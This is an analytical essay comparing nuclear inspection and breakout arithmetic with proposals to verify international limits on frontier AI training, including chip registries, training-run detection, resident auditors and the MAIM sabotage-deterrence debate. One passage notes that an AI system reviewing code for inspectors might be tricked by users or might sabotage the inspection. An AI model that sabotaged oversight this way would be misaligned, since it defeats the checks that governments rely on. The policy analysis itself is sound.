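The IAEA compares a gap in a state's nuclear material accounts with its "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly enough for one bomb. Baker cites critics who think a state could make a weapon with an eighth to a half of the official amounts, or 1–4 kg of plutonium.

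The missing 6 kg may never have left the plant. Plutonium dissolved in acid is hard to measure, and some of it sticks to pipes. If the plant's balance has a standard error of 1% of the plutonium it receives, that is 8 kg, more than the missing amount. Inspectors who want to catch 95% of thefts, and to raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time, can rely on the balance only for losses above about 3.3 standard errors, which here is 26 kg, or enough for three bombs.

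With a monthly balance, only about 67 kg arrives in each period, so the same 1% error comes to 0.67 kg and inspectors could detect a loss of about 2.2 kg. But a thief who took 700 g a month would have more than 8 kg after a year, and each month's loss would look like ordinary error. Inspectors therefore also have to add up the monthly balances, and they use seals and cameras so that they can trust an earlier count of material that nobody has touched.

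Inspectors can check material in containers by measuring a random sample. If 100 cans hold 1 kg of plutonium each and a thief has emptied eight, inspectors who weigh 31 random cans will find at least one empty can about 95% of the time. Baker reports that the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

Nuclear inspectors also need to detect diverted material before a state can make it into a weapon. They usually visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how much processing the material still needs before it can be used in a weapon. Critics say modern centrifuges have made these intervals too long.

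Material accounting does not cover a site that the state never declared. The IAEA looks for secret sites partly by searching for inconsistencies. Syria, for example, said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel destroyed the building that the agency believes was a secret reactor. Baker concludes that the agency depends on tips from national intelligence services to find secret sites. The IAEA's role is to investigate, so that other governments do not have to rely on a spy agency's claims.

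### Balances for chips and for weights

The material balance equation used for plutonium also works for chips, and in one respect works better, because measurement error cannot explain a missing chip. Suppose a data centre declares 40,000 Nvidia H100s, receives 10,000 more and scraps 2,000. Inspectors should find 48,000, so if they count 47,400, then 600 are missing. An operator might fill the racks with fakes, or with chips whose monitoring features no longer work, but inspectors can test a random sample. If 1% of 100,000 chips were fake, testing 300 at random would find at least one fake about 95% of the time.

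The material balance equation used in nuclear accounting cannot detect the copying of model weights. If a company declares one authorised copy in January, receives and ships none, and still has one in December, the balance is zero, even if a spy copied the file in March. Nuclear accounting works because a kilogram of plutonium cannot be in two places at once. An inspector could check every registered copy of the weights, but a stolen copy would not be on the register. Inspection proposals for AI therefore concentrate on chips and on training, before the weights exist.

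Inspectors could count every chip and still not know what the chips are being used for. Unlike uranium, whose enrichment level can be measured from a sample, a chip carries no trace of the model it helped train last month. Inspectors would have to monitor chips while they run or rely on records of their use.

### Four sets of plans

Baker compares how compliance with nonproliferation treaties, US–Soviet arms limits and nuclear test bans was checked. He concludes that compliance with rules on large-scale AI training would be no harder to check, provided that governments first develop secure ways to inspect chips and set up a limited inspection system they can expand later.

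Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would set common standards for national regulators and check that countries met them. Under a companion treaty, members would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. He also suggests a training project run jointly by the United States, its allies and private companies.

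The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, wants inspection to help halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, because its researchers believe that superintelligence built with today's methods could kill everyone. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with commentary. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American and Chinese controls on weights. The United States and China would run the system together, each with a veto. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by one of the drafters, lists 28 methods inspectors might use to enforce the treaty's ban on some kinds of research.

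| Proposal | What states or companies declare | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | Locations of data centres and accounts of their advanced chips | Inspectors using methods adapted from nuclear treaties |
| Belfield | Planned frontier training runs, large data centres, security measures, chip transfers and large foreign cloud jobs | National regulators, and later an international agency |
| Scher and colleagues | Every cluster larger than 16 H100s, and every training run above 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors on site, and a joint technical body |
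| Scher | Companies and researchers likely to be able to do banned research | Resident auditors, automated code review and intelligence services |

The draft treaty is the most specific proposal. Each country would have 120 days to list its chip clusters and move them into declared facilities, and would update the list at least every 90 days. It would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and could remove a broken chip from its records only after inspectors had certified its destruction.

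### Detecting a large training run

Belfield proposes starting with a registry of advanced chips, which he thinks could work with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. An auditor would then send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be working on an undeclared training run. The auditor can tell whether a chip is busy but not what it is computing, so they would need to compare the answers with the operator's usage reports to distinguish such a run from an ordinary customer's work.

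Scher and colleagues would allow data centres to keep running existing models, so their inspectors need to tell training from ordinary use. Training a large model requires constant data exchange between chips, while answering users' questions usually requires much less. Inspectors could measure power use, heat and network traffic, or limit the speed of the connections between chips to make large training runs impractical.

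Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, together with the data used between them. Inspectors would pick one interval, rerun it on chips they trusted, and check that the result matched the next saved copy. A false record would probably fail this test. But the test covers only declared work, so inspectors would still have to account for how the developer's chips were used the rest of the time.

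Many of the more elegant verification methods don't exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) acknowledges this but argues that physical access to data centres can often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat several layers at once, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues think the research needs to make significant progress before governments could rely on them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip features that could withstand a state trying to cheat in secret.

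Speed matters more here than in nuclear inspection. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half speed would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The table applies the same assumptions to larger clusters and shows how easily Scher and colleagues think others could find them.

| H100s in the cluster | How easily others could find it | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
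| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably easily | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Probably with difficulty | 4 months |
| 16 | With great difficulty | 2 years |

Monthly visits may be frequent enough to catch a state making a bomb, but the operator of a large data centre could complete a banned training run in a day. The draft treaty therefore requires continuous monitoring at declared sites instead of relying on the 90-day lists. The hardest case is a hidden cluster of about a thousand chips, which intelligence services might miss and which could finish the run in under two weeks. The 600 chips missing from the example above would take about 20 days.

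### What inspectors would learn

An IAEA inspector can weigh a can of plutonium without learning much about how to make a bomb, but an AI inspector may need to see exactly what a company most wants to hide. Under the draft treaty, a developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to submit all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the data centre, would have to approve the run in writing, so officials from either country could read code from the other country's companies and block their projects.

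Scher and colleagues propose some safeguards against leaks. The technical body's staff would view data under supervision, with a log of what they opened, and inspectors could not take storage devices away. Sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. They accept that inspection could still leak secrets and that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the treaty. They think this is worth it to avoid extinction, but a government that considers the danger remote would probably disagree.

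Belfield proposes much more limited inspections. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering, without reading any code. He notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. His plan would be easier for companies to accept, but inspectors would have little chance of noticing a new and dangerous training method.

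Scher suggests that an AI system could review a company's code and report only possible violations, so that no foreign inspector would see the code itself. Both sides would have to trust the AI system. Scher notes that users might trick it, that it might sabotage the inspection, and that inspectors would need proof that it had reviewed all the code it was supposed to.

Nuclear history gives some reason to think governments can overcome the fear that inspections will enable espionage. In the 1972 arms talks, the Soviet Union refused inspections for this reason, and the two sides relied on satellites. By the end of the 1980s, American and Soviet monitors were living beside each other's missile plants. Up to 30 people at each site watched the exits and measured outgoing loads, but they did not enter the plants. Host governments escorted visiting inspectors and supplied some of their equipment,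 which the inspectors could test for sabotage. Baker thinks AI companies' worries would be no greater than these governments' were if researchers could develop ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them. That is a major condition, because inspecting a company's training code would reveal much more than measuring a missile's length.

### Runs and experiments that declarations miss

A developer could split a training run across many undeclared sites. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each would have 1,600 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week if they could work as one cluster. They would take far longer over ordinary internet connections. The draft treaty counts chips as a single cluster if they are networked to work together, wherever they are, but that definition does not help to find them. Scher suggests restricting research on decentralised training because such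 training would undermine inspection. Belfield acknowledges that better methods for splitting runs, or more efficient algorithms, would weaken his case.

The 16-chip limit, like any compute threshold, would also have to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the limit would drop to about five chips within a year. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable and perhaps impossible. They want to ban some AI research mainly for this reason. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to update compute thresholds without banning research. Regulators would run a broad set of capability tests and lower the threshold whenever a developer matched an earlier result with less computing power. This could keep a rule current for a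 while, but the paper acknowledges that the tests are imprecise and would need a wide safety margin.

A ban on research would be even harder to check than a limit on training. Scher cites a finding that developers could have created about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s. A cluster of eight would cost about $250,000 and be half the size the draft treaty would allow without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

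Many ideas that work on a few chips fail at larger scale, so a laboratory doing banned research in secret would eventually want a large cluster to test and use what it had found. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on declared clusters and look for undisclosed methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had been doing banned research elsewhere. But the check would fail if the laboratory had its own secret data centre.

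Inspectors could also monitor researchers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. He would reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and offer asylum to them and their families. He expects criminal penalties to cut work on frontier AI to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative.

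Scher considers secret data centres the biggest gap and thinks it will widen as AI systems learn to do research. A covert project today needs both experts and chips, and an expert may reveal it. If models could do most of the work, the project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

Baker's history of nuclear inspection gives some reassurance, because he found no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind, including IAEA inspection with the Additional Protocol. But states are known to have attempted very few serious violations of those systems, and nobody can count the violations that inspectors missed. The IAEA's older system repeatedly failed to find undeclared sites, and Scher worries about the same kind of gap. Hidden AI research would be harder to spot than a hidden nuclear plant, because it leaves no radioactive particles and may need only a modest room of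 computers.

### The years it takes to build an agency

The IAEA began work in 1957, and by Belfield's count its member states took another 13 years to agree on the model for its inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the computing needed for a given AI skill kept falling threefold a year, it would fall about 1.6 million-fold in 13 years. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but if an AI agency developed as slowly as the IAEA, its first rules would probably be obsolete before inspectors could apply them.

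Belfield accepts that his institutions could take decades. He hopes that national testing institutes can gradually agree on common standards, which an agency would later enforce. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version of their treaty, starting with transparency measures. But their full system would need inspectors at every data centre that holds a declared cluster, and they acknowledge that no government is yet willing to create that system.

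Baker recommends starting early with an incomplete system, because the strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones, often after a scandal exposed the gaps. An early AI inspectorate could set legal precedents and train staff, even if it covered only a few large sites at first. He expects inspections of the largest data centres to cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. In 2022 the IAEA spent roughly $150 million on verification, which is tiny compared with the cost of frontier AI. The main difficulty would be political, because governments currently give AI security a lower priority than they gave to preventing nuclear war.

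### Auditors inside the companies

In 2026 support grew for a simpler proposal to place auditors with deep access inside the few companies that can train frontier models. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work within AI companies and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The case for resident auditors depends on there being few companies to inspect. Belfield thinks international rules could focus on the five to ten largest developers. Auditors at those companies could see models before release, read the code, check which jobs were using the chips and ask employees about anything that looked odd. They could start work without new chip features or a treaty. Regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher lists resident auditors among the most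 useful methods for companies that governments already know about.

Auditors are well placed to catch a known company that hides a test result or trains a larger model than it promised, but they would not find an undeclared military laboratory. American auditors could also do little about a company in Beijing unless China let them in, and each government would wonder whether the other's auditors reported everything. If access is voluntary, a company can restrict it just when the auditors find something embarrassing.

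Auditors seem a good first step for domestic regulation but a poor substitute for inspection between rival states. They could still help prepare for it, because a government that had never placed auditors in its own companies would have trouble explaining to another state what foreign inspectors should be allowed to see.

### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have agreed to talk about AI. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". After another summit in November, they still had only the dialogue and the channel, with no means for either side to check what the other was doing.

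An incident channel can help in an emergency, for example if one country's AI agents attack computers in the other and the first country's government wants to explain that it did not order the attack. It is much less useful for enforcing a limit on training, because each side would have to believe whatever the other chose to report.

The leading proposals differ on China's role. Belfield expects that rivalry, Chinese anger over chip controls and Western fears of espionage would probably keep China out of his agency. The draft treaty could not work without China, because if only the United States halted, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

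Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study reviewed by Hatz, offer one explanation for the lack of progress. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other's weapons and saw a shared interest in restraint. The United States and China have not reached a similar view of AI.

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow also started with communication. They opened their hotline in 1963, but their inspectors first entered each other's missile sites under a treaty signed in 1987. In the meantime, each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite well enough to check the limits agreed in 1972. Satellites today can detect a large data centre, but they cannot show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

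## Threshold states and the proposal to deter by sabotage

When inspectors catch a state cheating, other governments need to know how soon it could finish a weapon. Threshold states could finish soonest because they already have most of the materials and skills for a bomb, a capacity scholars call nuclear latency. Since 2025 some American writers have predicted a nuclear-style standoff over AI, in which each power would sabotage a rival that came too close to a decisive lead.

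### Japan and Iran

Japan has a civilian enrichment plant and has been building a large plant to extract plutonium from spent fuel since 1993. It holds more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium at home and several times as much in Britain and France. The IAEA assumes 8 kg of plutonium per bomb, so the domestic stock would be enough for over 1,000 weapons. Japanese governments have pledged since 1967 not to make or own nuclear weapons, and the country relies on the United States for its defence. IAEA inspectors monitor the plutonium.

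Iran was a more alarming threshold state. According to past American intelligence summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2025), Iran could produce nuclear weapons at some point, but it had halted its weapons programme and had not mastered every step of building them. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 408.6 kg on 17 May 2025, almost 50% more than in February.

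Breakout time depends on the uranium a state starts with and on how fast its centrifuges work:

breakout time = separative work still needed ÷ separative work the centrifuges do per day

Suppose a plant can do 5,000 separative work units a year, and its owner wants 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. That amount contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the IAEA's significant quantity.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Separative work | Time |
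|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | 6.9 tonnes | 5,000 units | 12 months |
| 3.67%, the limit in Iran's 2015 nuclear deal | 840 kg | 1,500 units | 3.5 months |
| 60% | 49 kg | 60 units | 4–5 days |

The figures vary with how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste, but in every case nearly all the work is done by the time the uranium is enriched to 60%. Doubling the number of centrifuges would halve the time in each row.

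American estimates for Iran were in the same range. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a State Department official said in March 2022 that Iran needed as little as one week to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, later told Congress it would take 10–15 days. In May 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated "probably less than one week". Army Recognition's *US intelligence says Iran could produce enough uranium for one nuclear bomb* reports that, according to US Strategic Command, the time fell from 10–15 days to under a week because Iran had a larger stockpile and better centrifuges.

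These official figures cover only the uranium. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association told Good Morning America that Iran could enrich enough uranium for 8 to 10 bombs within weeks, but would still have to turn it into metal and fit it with explosives, which could take up to a year. USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances* gives an estimate of several months to more than a year for a warhead mounted on a missile.

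A threshold state also keeps what it has learned. The 2015 deal limited Iran's enriched uranium and centrifuges so that breakout would take about a year. State Department officials thought that breakout would have taken less than a year even if Iran had returned to those limits, because its engineers had since learned to run more efficient centrifuges.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and began attacking the country again in February 2026. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) concludes that Iran's threshold status failed to deter major attacks, and that its security worsened from 2023 to 2025 as its nuclear capability grew. The second finding is only a correlation, and Iran's regional allies also suffered heavy losses in that period. Japan has far more plutonium than it would need for a bomb, yet nobody has attacked it. Other governments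 evidently consider a state's alliances, openness and hostility as well as its breakout time.

### A breakout time for computing

A similar calculation works for training an AI model:

time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of full speed)

An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of full speed, 100,000 of them do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the American and Chinese controls on weights in about 29 days. A million chips would need about three days, and 10,000 would need more than nine months. xAI's Memphis data centre held 100,000 in 2024, so by this measure a single company was then about a month away from the threshold.

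The arithmetic is correct, but it gives only the time needed to perform a certain amount of computing. A developer also needs to know which methods work at that scale, and often learns this from failed runs. It needs good data, and engineers who can keep 100,000 chips working together for weeks. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the chips that Washington licensed for G42 could perform 10²⁶ operations in 22 days, yet K2 Think, the country's best-known model at the time, still depended on Alibaba's Qwen. More chips alone would not have given its developers the experience to build their own replacement for Qwen.

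In another respect the 29 days may be too long, because a state can start from a published model, AI's closest equivalent to a stock of 60% uranium. DeepSeek showed with R1 that improving an existing model takes far less computing than training one from scratch, so the state can skip most of the work.

The biggest problem is that nobody knows how much computing would produce a decisive capability, or whether any amount would. Nuclear analysts can list the remaining steps to a bomb and estimate how long each would take. For AI, 10²⁶ operations is only a threshold that regulators chose, and if algorithms improve threefold a year, a skill that takes 29 days of computing to produce now will take about 10 days next year.

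### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI powers will respond to a rival nearing superintelligence much as the United States responded to Iran nearing a nuclear bomb. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former CEO of Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

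*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a three-part proposal. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors. Competitiveness means strengthening the economy and the armed forces through AI, for example by making more advanced chips at home. Deterrence rests on a prediction that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues predict a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that a state in control of a vastly superior AI could overpower all others, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. Other powers therefore have reason to disable such a project early. They might begin with spying and covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally threats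 against targets unrelated to AI. Knowing that others would respond this way, no state would try to build such an AI.

Under mutual assured destruction, a state that suffers a nuclear attack destroys the attacker in return, whereas under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states act before anyone has attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM to American preemption against Iran's nuclear programme. That makes Iran a more useful test of MAIM than the Cold War.

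The threat deters only if rivals can detect a dangerous project and stop it, and believe that AI has a decisive threshold worth fighting over. Critics have challenged all of these premises.

### Seeing a rival's project

A frontier data centre is hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it costs billions of dollars and gives off so much heat that its owners cannot easily put it underground. They also think most AI companies' security is lax enough for a well-resourced state to find out what the companies are doing.

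Jason Ross Arnold disagrees in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), arguing that chips and buildings are unreliable evidence of progress because a new algorithm or a better way of using data can matter as much. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. They might also miss a real breakthrough. His example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations.

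R1 is a fairly mild example, since it roughly matched a model OpenAI had already released. A similar surprise from the leading developer would be far more serious. Arnold also expects states to spread false information about their progress. He fears that uncertainty could make both sides quicker to attack, because a government that expects to be attacked on suspicion of a breakthrough has reason to strike first.

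Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They want rivals to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that each side would rely less on spies. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this is circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to attack over a line it cannot monitor, and it would get the means to monitor that line only if the threat worked.

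Iran's experience supports the critics. The IAEA stopped all on-site inspections in Iran when the June 2025 attacks began (IAEA 2025). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, the agency has done almost no safeguards work there since the February 2026 attacks. Sabotage that destroys equipment can also end the inspections that give other governments their best view of what is left.

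### Stopping it

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be feasible for now. Frontier developers depend on a few large sites, and a powerful state could block the supply chain for advanced chips for months or years. Protecting the sites and the supply chain would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on research.

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project but not to end it. Developers watch training runs closely and regularly save copies, so they can return to the last good copy if someone corrupts a run. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably destroyed only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. A comparable attack on AI chips would have to succeed against different kinds of hardware, run by different companies, before anyone turned off the power. In the war games that MIRI describes, covert sabotage slowed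 both the American and Chinese projects without halting either.

Other critics doubt that a government would risk a larger attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American AI dominance to the risk of nuclear war. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it may as well continue and hope to escape sabotage.

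Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A state that expects sabotage has to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research. If rivals direct their threats at the riskiest methods, developers may choose safer ones. A state that hardens its data centres while refusing to talk gives everyone else clear evidence of its intentions.

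Iran's case suggests that sabotage can delay a nuclear programme but may need repeating. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* describes a leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which found that the June 2025 strikes had set Iran's programme back by only months. The agency had little confidence in that finding, and other American officials claimed much greater damage. The second campaign began eight months after the first. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and China has hundreds, so the fact that the United States bombed Iranian centrifuges is weak evidence that the United States or China would bomb the other's data centres.

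The strategy's nonproliferation and deterrence parts are also in tension. Developers would have to protect their weights against terrorists and criminals while staying exposed enough for a rival state to monitor and disrupt their work. On RAND's five-level security scale, a company would need roughly the third level, meant to stop criminal groups, but would alarm its rivals if it reached the fifth. Staying in that range would be hard, particularly when American developers are under pressure to improve their security against China. One defender of *Superintelligence Strategy*, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, even counted stealing a rival's weights as a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states.

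### Whether a decisive threshold exists

If the strategic value of AI rises gradually, as Kahn and Horowitz argued in AI Frontiers, rivals have no particular moment to attack and much less reason to attack at all.

Hendrycks and Khoja see the danger in an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that runs without people. A state with thousands of AI systems doing this work might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. They propose making such a fleet a red line that would provoke sabotage. MIRI objects that developers will never cross that line in one visible step, because each new model makes researchers a little faster. A state could advance in small stages, none alarming enough to start a war over.

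A simple formula shows how both arguments can be partly right. Suppose AI systems take over a share of the time that research requires and do it almost instantly:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share automated)

Automating half of the research work doubles its pace, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. The automated share can therefore rise gradually, as MIRI expects, while the pace increases sharply near the end, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear. At ten times the old pace, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress. Real gains would be smaller because experiments still take time and chips. Spies would also struggle to tell 90% automation from 99%, although research would be ten times faster at 99%.

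Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects the gains to arrive unevenly and over a longer period. New drugs still need trials and new weapons still need factories, so a lead in AI may take years to become a military advantage. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even human-level AI would let a state disarm a nuclear rival. An attacker could not rehearse such a strike, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep important systems off computer networks.

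If Fearon is right, there is probably no decisive threshold, but leaders might still act as if there were one. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about a rival's AI. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither American nor Chinese officials seemed to expect a sudden decisive moment. The two countries agreed that September to hold regular talks on advanced AI, which shows growing concern but not necessarily a belief that sabotage would be justified.

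Hendrycks and Khoja do not think deterrence requires a precise threshold. American generals have never defined exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no state has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid. Governments could start with a vague red line and clarify it through talks. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a national blackout, but a company could automate most of its research without outsiders knowing.

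### Hardening data centres

The dispute affects where states should build data centres and how well they should protect them. Hendrycks and colleagues would place them far from cities, so that a strike would kill few civilians, and would avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals suspected a bid for dominance. Mazarr would instead have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would disperse, conceal and defend the sites so that an attack looked pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on what kept the Cold War nuclear rivalry stable.

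Whether it is better to protect AI sites from attack depends on how quickly a lead could become decisive. If advantages build up over years, well-protected sites give both sides less reason to strike first. But if a few months of automated research could settle the contest, protection could let one side gain a decisive lead without interruption. MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That would also delay many of AI's ordinary benefits.

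### Estimating who could catch up

The idea of a threshold state remains useful for AI if officials use it to estimate how quickly a country could match a skill that another country's model has already shown, rather than how far it is from a decisive capability, which they cannot calculate. They can base the estimate on the country's chips, its experienced engineers and the open models it could start from. A state with all three could probably catch up fast, even if its current models are mediocre.

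The measured gap between Chinese and American models, about seven months on average, is better evidence for this than the 29-day calculation, because it reflects the staff, methods and data that the calculation leaves out. A government that learns of a dangerous new skill could plan its defences around a period of about seven months, or a shorter one if a rival has a large idle cluster.

The same approach would help with chip exports. Selling 100,000 chips to a country with few experienced developers adds little to its ability to catch up this year. But engineers can move there, and once they have learned to run large clusters, later export limits will not take that knowledge away, just as the limits Iran accepted in 2015 did not remove its nuclear expertise.

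Countries in this position would find it hard to reassure others in the way that Japan does. Inspectors can seal a store of plutonium and check that nobody has opened it, but a data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model within a day. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to be visibly different, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing access to large markets. These differences could help a state show that its civilian data centres are not weapons projects, but would not help with a civilian model that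 turns out to be good at hacking.
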